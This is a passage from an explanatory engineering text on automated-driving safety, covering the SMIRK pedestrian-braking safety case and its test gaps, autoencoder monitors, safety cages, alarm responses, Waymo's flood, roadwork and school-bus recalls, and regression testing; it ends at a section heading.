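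The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor was much more useful on damaged images. With the strongest artificial noise, the detector made an error on 81.6% of images. The monitor of internal features caught only a small fraction of these errors, probably because the noise had disrupted the features that monitor relied on. The OOD monitor, which measured the image directly, caught all of the errors. But it also rejected nearly every image with the weakest noise, although the detector was right on 68% of them.

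## Worked example: pedestrian braking in a deliberately small domain

SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians, combines a narrow operational design domain (ODD), pairwise tests and an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor. It runs only in a driving simulator, but its code, data and safety case are public, so outsiders can trace the work from its requirements to its test results. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present the safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian recognition in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 items of evidence and argument, and found that the safety case was large even for a very small ODD.

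### One road, one pedestrian

SMIRK's ODD is a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, with clear lane markings and a gravel shoulder. The weather is clear, the sun is overhead and the sensors are clean. The car travels at no more than 70 km/h and there is no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so a person lying on the road is out of scope.

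SMIRK leaves the driving to the driver and brakes only in an emergency. The radar first detects an object and calculates how long until the car hits it if neither changes speed or direction. If that is less than four seconds, a deep neural network (DNN) looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, checks whether the pedestrian resembles the training data. A few hand-written rules then check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is on the ground. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes all these checks, and it always brakes at full power.

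The team considered two hazards, missing a pedestrian and what they call ghost braking, where SMIRK brakes for something else, such as an animal or a traffic cone. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but also as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it. The requirements therefore limit both. Within 50 metres, SMIRK may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images. Within 80 metres, it may make at most one false detection per thousand images.

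### Eight people and five shapes

The simulator's catalogue contained eight suitable human figures. The team ran 616 scenarios for each one, 4,928 in all. In 560 of the 616, the pedestrian crosses the road from the left or right at one of four speeds and seven angles, starting at one of ten distances. In the other 56, the pedestrian moves along the road towards the car or away from it. The team also ran 100 scenarios with objects that SMIRK should not brake for: a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder, each crossing the road in 20 ways. The car stood still throughout while its camera recorded ten images per second.

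The data requirements specify pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. But the pedestrians in the published scenarios all move, at 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second, even though the ODD includes stationary pedestrians.

Random images from this collection would have made a poor test, since the same figure in the same clothes would have appeared in both the training and the test data. The team instead divided the data by appearance:

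| Dataset | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casually dressed man, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casually dressed woman, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This split tests whether SMIRK recognises people it has never seen, but it also changes the mix of people SMIRK learns from. The full collection is 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children, which roughly follows pedestrian deaths in Sweden, with more women to reduce gender bias. The development data contain two men, one woman and no children, so the balance of the full collection does not carry over to training.

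The detector is YOLOv5s, a standard open-source network with about 7.5 million parameters. It processes the whole image once, draws a box around each possible pedestrian and gives each box a confidence score. The team trained it from scratch and set it to report only boxes that score at least 0.448. They chose this threshold to keep false detections on the development data within the limit.

A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian is 60 pixels tall and the network draws a box that is the right width but covers only 25 of those pixels. The overlap is 25/60, or 42%, so this counts as a false detection, even though SMIRK would be right to brake. The count of false detections therefore overstates ghost braking.

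### The autoencoder

SMIRK's autoencoder compresses each image to 1,024 numbers. If the average squared error of the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake. The team chose this threshold so that the number of rejected images in the validation part of the development data roughly matched the number of images showing a cylinder.

The autoencoder first received the whole camera image. This worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cylinder occupies so few pixels that it hardly affected the score. The final version therefore receives only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to fixed dimensions, and is much better at rejecting shapes such as cylinders. The published results do not show whether it can still recognise fog or nightfall.

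At close range, the autoencoder could not reliably separate cylinders from people. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of close-range training images, since most pedestrians in the data are further away. They compared using the autoencoder at all distances with using it only beyond 10, 20 or 30 metres. It was most accurate beyond 30 metres, but that limit would have left SMIRK without this check on anything nearer, so they chose 10 metres.

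At 70 km/h the car covers the last 10 metres in half a second, so switching off the autoencoder there makes little difference for a pedestrian already in its path. The radar will usually have reported the pedestrian from further away, because at any closing speed above 2.5 metres per second, the car covers more than 10 metres in four seconds. Switching off the autoencoder matters more when someone steps in front of the car at the last moment. SMIRK will then brake even if the person looks unfamiliar, but it will also brake for any shape that the detector mistakes for a person.

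A rejection is also permanent. Because each scenario contains only one object, the team adopted the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If the autoencoder rejects a pedestrian at 60 metres, SMIRK will not brake for that person at 50 metres or at 5, whatever the later images show.

### 25 tests for 2,430 combinations

To test the complete system, the team described each pedestrian scenario by three starting positions, three ranges of distance, six appearances, three walking speeds, five directions and three ranges of car speed, which gives 2,430 combinations. A program reduced these to 25 scenarios that, according to Borg and colleagues, cover every pair of values. The shapes have five factors and 324 combinations, which the program reduced to 13 scenarios.

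Six appearances and five directions form 30 pairs, and each scenario contains exactly one pair, so 25 scenarios can't cover them all. The published list includes only 21 of the 30.

All 30 pairs are possible, so the nine missing ones can't be justified as impossible cases, which a test program may leave out. They all involve a pedestrian walking straight towards the car or away from it. It makes sense to exclude these directions for someone who starts five metres to the side, because they would walk parallel to the road and never enter the car's path, but any of the six people could also start in the centre of the road. Only one scenario has a pedestrian coming straight towards the car.

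Other pairs are missing too. The construction worker never starts in the centre of the road and never stands still, so no scenario shows a road worker standing in the car's lane. None of the shapes stands still or starts on the road either, although the team's list includes both values. SMIRK therefore never had to ignore a stationary cone in its lane, which is probably how cars most often encounter cones.

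The claim of complete pairwise coverage is therefore wrong for the published scenarios, and the safety case can't rely on it for the missing pairs. This doesn't affect the results of the scenarios the team ran. The team also repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% to every number, but these changes leave the person the same and barely alter the direction, so they don't cover the missing pairs. Completing the pairs of appearance and direction would take only nine more scenarios. An assessor can find this kind of error without running the simulator, by multiplying the numbers of values for the two parameters that have the most and comparing the result with the number of tests.

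### Results on images

Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the networks tested them on the verification data. The data contain 208,884 images, 97% of which show a pedestrian.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
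| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made too many false detections. Adding the autoencoder solved this by rejecting every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a person. It also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones, or about nine correct detections for each false one. That ratio would be different on a road where most objects are not pedestrians.

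The limit in the last row is also doubtful. The written requirement allows 1% of sequences to have more than one miss in five images, but the results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK's 2.3% meets only the 3% limit. If the misses within 80 metres were independent, only about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more. The actual figure is about six times higher, so in SMIRK, too, one miss makes another more likely.

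### The construction worker

Nearly all the additional misses involve one person. The verification data contain almost equal numbers of images of the woman, the boy and the construction worker, none of whom appeared in the development data.

| Person | Images missed by the detector alone | Images missed with the autoencoder | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |
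| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

Most of the boy's misses occurred more than 80 metres away, where he occupied very few pixels and the requirements no longer applied. Of the three people, the detector found the construction worker most easily, but the autoencoder then rejected him in 2,546 images, all within 50 metres. If about a third of the images at that range showed him, SMIRK missed him in roughly 8% of those, which is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three people is 3.2%.

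Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. They examine children separately as the most difficult group and show that SMIRK stays within the limits for them. The same results include figures for the construction worker, under "males", but they don't analyze these in the same way. One robustness requirement is that SMIRK must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, so an average over three people is not enough to show that SMIRK meets this requirement.

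The construction worker also shows that two requirements conflict. SMIRK has to recognise people regardless of appearance, but it also has to reject false detections that don't resemble the training data. The autoencoder measures only that resemblance, so it can't distinguish an unfamiliar person from an unfamiliar object. A threshold low enough to reject every pyramid also rejected the worker, whom the detector had correctly recognised. Adding construction workers to the training data would probably help in this case, but SMIRK could still reject people in other unfamiliar clothes.

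### Results in the simulator

In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK began to brake as soon as the radar estimated the time to collision at less than four seconds. It avoided a collision in 23 of them and never braked for a shape. It also passed the repeated scenarios with random changes. The networks took at most 52 milliseconds per image, about half the time allowed.

In one of the two collisions, a woman started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second. This was the only scenario in which someone came straight towards the car. SMIRK braked, but the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second. In the other collision, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to 3.11 metres per second. Both count as passes because the test only required SMIRK to begin braking.

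The short distances don't fully explain these poor results. If the car had braked at 8 m/s² from the moment the first woman began to run, it would have hit her at less than 4 m/s. In the second scenario, the same braking would have stopped the car in about 8 metres. The brakes must therefore have started late or worked poorly. The reported delay of zero doesn't rule out a late start, because the team measured it from the radar's warning, which excludes any time the radar took to detect the danger.

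The scenarios also tested high speeds less than the plan suggests. The car started at less than 10 metres per second (36 km/h) in 14 of the 25 scenarios, and several recorded speeds fall outside the planned ranges. In scenario 6, for example, the car should have started at 15 to 20 metres per second, but the results list 3.73.

### What a rejection means

When the autoencoder rejects a pedestrian, SMIRK does nothing and leaves the driver in control. It has no display or sound, so the driver doesn't learn that it detected someone and rejected the detection.

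This may be defensible if the driver is attentive, because a driver who is watching the road is no worse off than in a car without SMIRK. At 70 km/h, a collision four seconds away is 78 metres ahead, and hard braking takes about 24 metres, so the driver has about 2.8 seconds to start braking. Someone who needs 1.5 seconds to react still has more than a second to spare. But unnecessary full braking could cause an accident that the driver can't prevent, for example if another car is following closely. Missing some pedestrians to avoid this is a reasonable tradeoff in a driver-assistance system, though the argument is weaker in SMIRK's ODD, where there are no other cars.

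The argument fails if the driver comes to rely on SMIRK and looks away, as the operator did in Tempe. If the driver is looking at a phone for those 2.8 seconds, a rejection has the same effect as having no emergency braking. The safety case rates a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, but the simulations included no human drivers, so they provide no evidence for that rating.

In a driverless car, nobody is there to take over. By the time the autoencoder rejects a pedestrian, the radar has picked up an object on a collision course and the detector has classified it as a person. Continuing at full speed because the person looks unusual would be the most dangerous response. The same monitor might still be useful in a driverless taxi, but its alarm would have to make the car more cautious.

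Even with a different response, this autoencoder would not flag every unfamiliar pedestrian. It checks only objects the detector has already identified as people, so it never receives the image of anyone the detector misses.

### What the simulation leaves untested

Apart from moving clouds, nothing appears in the simulated scenes unless the team adds it. The detector's only examples of non-pedestrians were therefore empty roads, fields and a few cylinders. When the team left out the cylinders, the detector could not reliably distinguish people from basic shapes. A real country road has signposts, trees, animals and shadows, and the results don't show how often SMIRK would mistake one of them for a person.

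The radar was simplified too, with one signature for all pedestrians and a simple spherical one for all the shapes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. In earlier work, they found that very similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in two simulators.

RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the code, warns that SMIRK must never be used in a real vehicle. It also notes that the project assumes compliance with ISO 26262, the standard for faults, without demonstrating it. The safety case therefore covers only the risks that machine learning adds.

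Tests of commercial emergency braking are moving towards the conditions that SMIRK leaves out. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues report in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* that the European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP is expanding its assessments from 2026 to check how robust these systems are in situations closer to real traffic.

Extending SMIRK in that direction would quickly undo the advantage of its small domain. Adding the taxi's four values each for rain, daylight and airborne particles would raise its 2,430 combinations to 155,520. A second pedestrian, described by the same five factors as the first, would multiply that by 810, to about 126 million. The second pedestrian would also undermine the rule that makes rejections permanent, because SMIRK would have to keep track of which person it had rejected.

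## Decide what the vehicle does after an alarm

SMIRK leaves the response to a human driver, but a driverless taxi can't, so its engineers have to choose a response to each kind of alarm in advance. Every response takes time and creates its own hazard, and a taxi that detects a danger early can still respond wrongly.

### Responses and the distance they need

Suppose the taxi is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. With speed v, a delay t between detection and full braking, and deceleration b, its stopping distance is

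v·t + v²/(2b)

If the delay is half a second and the taxi brakes at 8 m/s² (hard braking on dry asphalt), it needs 6.9 + 12.1 = 19 metres to stop. The table compares this with gentler responses, based on comfortable braking at 2 m/s², four seconds to reach the kerb, and ten seconds for a remote worker to study the camera images and answer.

| Response | Distance covered | Hazard it creates |
|---|---|---|
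| Emergency stop in lane (8 m/s²) | 19 m | A car following closely may hit the taxi |
| Firm stop in lane (4 m/s²) | 31 m | The taxi blocks the lane |
| Slow comfortably to 20 km/h | 47 m | The taxi still reaches the danger unless it does something else |
| Comfortable stop in lane | 55 m | The taxi blocks the lane |
| Pull over and stop | 111 m | The taxi may cut across a cyclist, and the kerb may be no safer than the lane |
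| Ask a remote worker and keep driving | 139 m before the answer | The worker may be busy or the connection may fail |

The taxi can also switch to a simpler function, such as following its lane slowly without overtaking. The switch can happen in a fraction of a second, but the simpler function may not suit the scene. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner in the work-zone tests, could not change lanes even when cones closed its lane.

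Late detection removes these options one by one. Suppose a mattress lies 40 metres ahead. If the taxi detects it immediately, it can make a firm stop with nine metres to spare. If the detector misses the mattress for one second, 26 metres remain and only an emergency stop can prevent a collision. After two seconds, 12 metres remain, and the taxi hits the mattress at 37 km/h even with the hardest braking. On a wet road, where the tyres allow braking at only 4 m/s², the taxi hits the mattress at about 23 km/h after a one-second delay.

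Slowing down early gives the taxi more options. At 20 km/h, it can make a firm stop in less than seven metres, and it travels 56 metres instead of 139 while it waits for the remote worker.

The right response also depends on the probability p that the alarm is true. A response is worthwhile if

p × harm it prevents > (1 − p) × harm it causes in a false alarm

Suppose slowing down prevents 1,000 times as much harm in a true alarm as it causes in a false one. Slowing down is then worthwhile if p is above about 0.1%. An emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision, so its ratio may be only 50, which raises the threshold to about 2%. If one alarm in 106 is true, as with the stricter monitor in the earlier example, the taxi should slow down but not make an emergency stop. Engineers can only estimate these ratios, but even rough values show why responding to all alarms in the same way is a poor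 design.

### Safety cages

A safety cage is a separate mechanism that monitors a network and overrides or rejects its output when the input or output looks unsafe. Borg and colleagues recommended this design for cars in 2018. A cage can be a short hand-written program, so engineers can review its source code as ISO 26262 requires, which they can't usefully do with a DNN.

A simple cage limits the taxi's speed. Suppose a network proposes a speed, and the cage receives the distance d to the nearest obstacle in the lane. Solving the stopping-distance formula for v gives the highest speed from which the taxi can still stop:

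v_max = √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt

With b = 4 m/s², t = 0.5 s and 40 m clear, the limit is √(4 + 320) − 2 = 16 m/s, or 58 km/h, so the cage accepts a proposed speed of 50 km/h. With 20 m clear, the limit drops to 39 km/h, and the cage brakes regardless of what the network proposes.

Engineers can prove that this cage prevents the taxi from hitting an obstacle ahead, because the proof involves only a few numbers. The proof needs three assumptions:

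- No obstacle is nearer than the reported distance.
- The brakes achieve at least the deceleration b after the delay t.
- Nothing enters the gap while the taxi is braking.

There is some evidence that simple mechanisms of this kind help. In the work-zone tests, the planner Pluto scored much higher with a rule-based safety mechanism than without one. In the Tempe crash, Volvo's emergency braking could have acted as a cage around Uber's software. It avoided the collision in most of Volvo's simulations of the crash.

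### How far guard rails reduce the problem

The automotive architect in Borg and colleagues' survey said that guard rails make state-space explosion a lesser problem, and for planning this is largely right. A learned planner could face trillions of situations, too many for anyone to check what it proposes in each. The speed cage removes the need to check its proposals for collisions with stationary obstacles, because the cage will brake if the planner proposes a dangerous speed.

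The weak point is the distance d, because it comes from perception. If the detector overlooks a cyclist and reports a clear road for 100 metres, the cage allows the taxi to drive into her. Engineers can give the cage its own sensor, such as a radar, but this helps only if the planner and the cage don't fail together. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous speed once every 10,000 kilometres, and the cage fails to correct one in 1,000 of these proposals. The combination then fails once every 10 million kilometres. If both use the same camera and low sun often blinds it, the cage might miss half of the dangerous proposals, and the combination would fail once every 20,000 kilometres.

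Assumptions about other road users also limit what a cage can do. Suppose a pedestrian on the pavement could step into the taxi's path in τ seconds. To rule out a collision, the taxi must either pass before she gets there or be able to stop in front of her. This is possible at every distance only if

v ≤ 2b(τ − t)

With b = 8 m/s², t = 0.5 seconds and τ = 1 second, the limit is 8 metres per second, or 29 km/h. If she is close enough to step out in half a second, the limit is zero and the taxi can't pass her. A usable cage therefore has to assume that pedestrians rarely step out without warning, so its guarantee doesn't cover the times when they do, and such rare behaviour is hard to find in data.

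A cage also protects only against the hazards that engineers have listed. One that measures the distance to solid obstacles won't keep the vehicle out of deep water. Most cages are designed on the assumption that stopping is safe, which is untrue on a level crossing or in rising floodwater.

The architect's argument is therefore a good reason to build a cage, but not to dismiss state-space explosion. A cage greatly reduces what engineers must verify about the planner, but the input space of perception is just as large, and engineers still have to work out which hazards the cage should cover.

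### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to Waymo's recall report to the regulator NHTSA, the taxi "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The San Francisco news site SFist reported that the water swept the taxi into a creek.

At 40 mph, a firm stop at 4 m/s² takes about 49 metres. The recall report doesn't give the distance at which the taxi detected the water. But it describes the defect as software that "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road, which suggests that the taxi responded wrongly, not that it detected the water too late. Waymo left the cause field blank, so the public record doesn't show whether the error was in a rule, a learned planner or an estimate of the water's depth.

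Slowing down is a reasonable first response to water. Most wet patches are shallow, and a taxi that stops for every one on a fast road is likely to cause rear-end collisions. SFist reports that some earlier Waymo taxis stopped in traffic for small puddles, and suspects that the later software overcompensated. But slowing down helps only if the software uses the extra time to decide whether to stop.

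On the day of the incident, Waymo changed the operating limits for all 3,791 taxis with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The new limits exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads, and Waymo enforces them through weather controls and changes to the taxis' maps. In effect, the company reduced the operational design domain (ODD). The recall report mentions no change to what a taxi does once it detects water, and describes the final remedy as still in development. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy.

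Weather limits work only if the company knows where flooding is likely. On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the authorities had issued a flash-flood advisory, according to Waymo's statement in AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). One of the newspaper's videographers was in a taxi that got stuck three times:

- It tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. A remote worker had to reverse it out.
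- About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It took 5 to 10 minutes to get out by itself.
- Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through. A remote worker reversed it out again.

A trip that normally takes 20 minutes took two and a half hours. A message gave an estimated wait of 54 minutes for roadside help, but a car with a human driver picked her up after about 20 minutes.

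If she is right that the taxi entered the second flood at normal speed, that failure differed from the one in San Antonio, where the taxi slowed down. The software may have failed to detect the water or misjudged its depth. The car park shows that a taxi has to check where it will stop as carefully as the road ahead. AJC also asked how a taxi would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict, but Waymo did not answer.

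By 21 May, Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been without it since late April (TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). Six months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) mentioned the weather limits and the software safeguards Waymo had said it was working on, but reported no final remedy.

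Roadworks have caused similar problems. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in June, Waymo describes taxis that could drive into motorway construction zones at speed. The software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. More training images of cones could help it recognise the zones, but would not correct its priorities.

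### Taxis that stop in the way

During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, self-driving taxis often caused problems by stopping. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that halted in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get round it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). On Fell Street, three specialists spent half an hour trying to move another taxi remotely before they got it into the right-hand lane. A third taxi pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half.

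Stopping was probably safer for the passengers than driving into water of unknown depth, but on Oak Street it shifted some of the risk to other drivers. In Austin in May, a taxi had also blocked traffic at water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble (FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*). To respond better, the vehicle would need an estimate of the depth, or a safe place to wait before it reached the water.

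The recall's interim limits were for faster roads, so these incidents do not show that the limits failed. It is also unclear whether Waymo had made its software more cautious about water since April, or whether the software had always behaved differently on slower city streets.

A company can also change how its whole fleet operates. Waymo had reduced the number of taxis on the road as the storm approached, but on 18 November it suspended the service only after 11 a.m. The mayor said at least five taxis got stuck in the flooding (Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026)). Before the next storm, on 23 November, Waymo suspended the service at 4 a.m. Suspending early avoids the need to detect each flooded street, but people lose the service even on streets that stay dry.

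### When many taxis need help at once

Remote help works well if taxis need it at different times. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's taxis needed it at the same time because they required a "confirmation check" from a human before crossing junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Hundreds of requests overwhelmed the staff and 1,600 taxis stalled, according to the Chronicle report quoted by Slashdot.

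An example with invented figures shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each of 1,600 taxis normally needs one minute of a worker's help every hour. On average, 27 workers are busy, so a staff of 40 looks sufficient. Now suppose that during a power cut, every taxi reaches a dark junction after three minutes of driving, needs one minute of help, and then drives on to the next. Each taxi would need help a quarter of the time, so avoiding a queue would take 400 workers.

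With only 40 workers, the staff can handle 40 requests a minute, so each of the 1,600 taxis gets an answer once every 40 minutes. It drives for three of those minutes and stands still for the other 37. The stationary taxis also block streets, which could delay anyone sent to move them.

Average demand is therefore a poor guide to how many remote workers a fleet needs, because one cause can affect every taxi in a city and all of them may respond in the same way. A power cut can also disable the mobile network, and then more workers would not help. The taxi needs a fallback that works without a reply from a remote worker, such as treating a junction whose traffic lights are out as one where everyone must stop and take turns. If the software's uncertainty is still too high, the taxi can wait at the kerb before the junction. Engineers can test the fallback by simulating the whole fleet during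 a power cut. A test with one taxi and one available worker would not reveal the problem.

### Rules for minimal risk conditions

When a taxi can't safely continue its trip, its last resort is a minimal risk condition. In January 2020, the British standards body BSI defined this as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision. By June, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defined it as a "stable, stopped condition" that a driver or system brings the vehicle to to reduce the risk of a crash. The later definition is easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a car has stopped. It is also easier to satisfy, because a car can reduce the risk without stopping in the best available place.

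On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). They must also monitor their vehicles in service. According to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the text became UN Regulation No. 185. It relies more on a safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

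The UN rules set out when a vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it should get there or where it should stop. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The guidance lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space as examples. Stopping in the lane from 50 km/h can take 19 metres, while driving to the nearest parking space may take several minutes, so the choice depends heavily on how early the system detects the problem.

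The engineering society SAE proposed clarifying that a system leaving its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not a person is available to take over (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). Manufacturers must report when a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed to reach. In another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE notes that the rules don't require such a report when the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or when it comes into conflict with other road users on the way there. SAE also notes that the rules don't define an unsafe place. On that reading, a taxi that stopped with its parking brake on in one of the last passable lanes of a flooded street would have reached the condition, and the manufacturer would not have to report a failure.

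## Repair a gap and check the repair

After a taxi has driven into floodwater or blocked a street, its engineers have to prevent a repeat without breaking what already works. They follow a cycle of finding the triggering condition, gathering variants of it, choosing a repair, retesting the whole system, releasing the new version and monitoring it on the road.

### From one failure to a repair

Suppose the driverless taxi brakes late for an electric scooter at dusk. The engineers replay the recording in a simulator and change one thing at a time. If the taxi also brakes late at noon, dusk is not the triggering condition. If it brakes in time for a cyclist at the same speed, the problem probably lies in how the software handles scooters.

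One recording isn't enough to repair the gap, because a network retrained on it could just learn the colour of that rider's coat. The team searches its logs for other scooters, films some on a test track and simulates more at different speeds and angles. It uses some of the riders and streets only for testing, as SMIRK's developers did with some people.

The engineers can then choose between four kinds of repair, or combine them:

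| Repair | When it suits | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a network | The network fails to recognise or predict something | The improvement can extend to variants nobody recorded | Outputs can change for any input, so everything needs retesting |
| Add or change a rule | The software recognises the situation but responds wrongly | Engineers can read the rule and sometimes prove that it works | The rule fails if perception is wrong, and it can conflict with other rules |
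| Change the map | The problem belongs to one place | The change is quick and leaves other streets alone | The map goes out of date and doesn't show moving hazards |
| Narrow the operational design domain (ODD) | No other repair is ready, or a failure could be severe | The taxi meets the danger less often straight away | People lose the service, and the taxi has to detect the new limit |

Retraining is the natural choice for the scooter, but it takes time. Meanwhile, a rule could make the taxi slow down for any "pedestrian" moving faster than 15 km/h. The rule would help only if the detector registers the rider at all, so it is a poor substitute for recognising scooters.

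After its taxis drove into closed motorway construction zones in 2026, Waymo narrowed its ODD before updating the software. In the recall report published by NHTSA (2026), Waymo says it restricted motorway driving until it could identify and address the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed motorway trips from 25 June.

Before release, the team also looks for regressions, which are situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't. An overall score can hide them. If a new version passes 60 more scooter scenes but fails 20 school-bus scenes that the old one passed, the total still rises by 40. The team therefore needs a separate limit on regressions for each dangerous class of situation.

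Releasing the update to a few taxis first limits the harm from a regression that the tests missed, but it also gives the team less evidence. If the whole fleet meets 3,000 school buses a week, 5% of it meets 150. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 encounters has only a 14% chance of appearing in those 150 encounters.

### What fleet logs and shadow mode find

A taxi can't send the company everything its cameras record. One uncompressed one-megapixel colour camera at ten frames a second produces about 108 gigabytes an hour. The car therefore saves the minute around each trigger, which can be a hard stop, a collision, a request for remote help or an alarm from an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor. Engineers search these recordings for cases like the one they want to repair.

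This works badly for mistakes that look like normal driving. A taxi that overlooks a school bus's flashing lights and drives past it doesn't brake hard or hit anything, and its log may record the bus as an ordinary parked one. To find such a case, engineers have to search stored recordings with a different detector or get a report from outside the car.

In shadow mode, the car runs a second model alongside the one that drives. The second model receives the same sensor data but doesn't control the car, and the car saves the moments when the two disagree. Suppose the version that drives waits behind a school bus while the new one would pull out. The disagreement would expose the new version's fault before release, without endangering anyone. A disagreement could also expose a fault in the old version, if it drove on when the new one would have waited.

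Shadow mode misses the errors that both versions make, which may be many if they learned from the same images. It also misses the consequences of the new model's own actions. The new model might steer towards the edge of the lane, but the driving model keeps the car in the middle, so the new one never has to recover. Engineers need closed-loop simulation or supervised driving to test that. Neither method records anything on roads or in weather that the fleet avoids.

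Some companies can instead compare the model with a human driver, but the human may be wrong. Cameras on the school district's buses in Austin, Texas, record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A model that correctly waits for the bus would differ from the driver in each of those cases.

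### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo taxi in Atlanta approached a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The taxi came from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the bus's left side. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

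Waymo filed recall 25E084, which covers 3,067 taxis, on 10 December. Its report describes a conflict between two parts of the software. Waymo had designed the taxis not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A later software version, of 20 August, changed how the taxis predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, the software sometimes treated a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and made the taxi drive on.

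This was a regression. Each part may have seemed reasonable on its own, but the fault appeared only when the parts ran together. A test could have revealed it only if the simulated bus stood still long enough for the software to determine that the taxi was in the way.

According to Waymo, field monitoring found the first known case, also on 22 September, when a taxi slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. The filing doesn't name the city, so it is unclear whether this was the Atlanta incident. In October, engineers investigated why taxis were passing stopped buses at a higher rate and found the conflict. Fleet logging helped them find it because the company was already counting such passes.

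Waymo released the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying put for a school bus. Waymo linked the defect to no collisions and to 12 traffic citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November.

The recall report doesn't mention training data. A change to "the method for predicting" could mean a retrained network, a different algorithm or both. The remedy sounds like a change in priorities, but Waymo doesn't explain how it made the change. The evidence therefore doesn't support recording this case as a training gap.

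### The passes that followed

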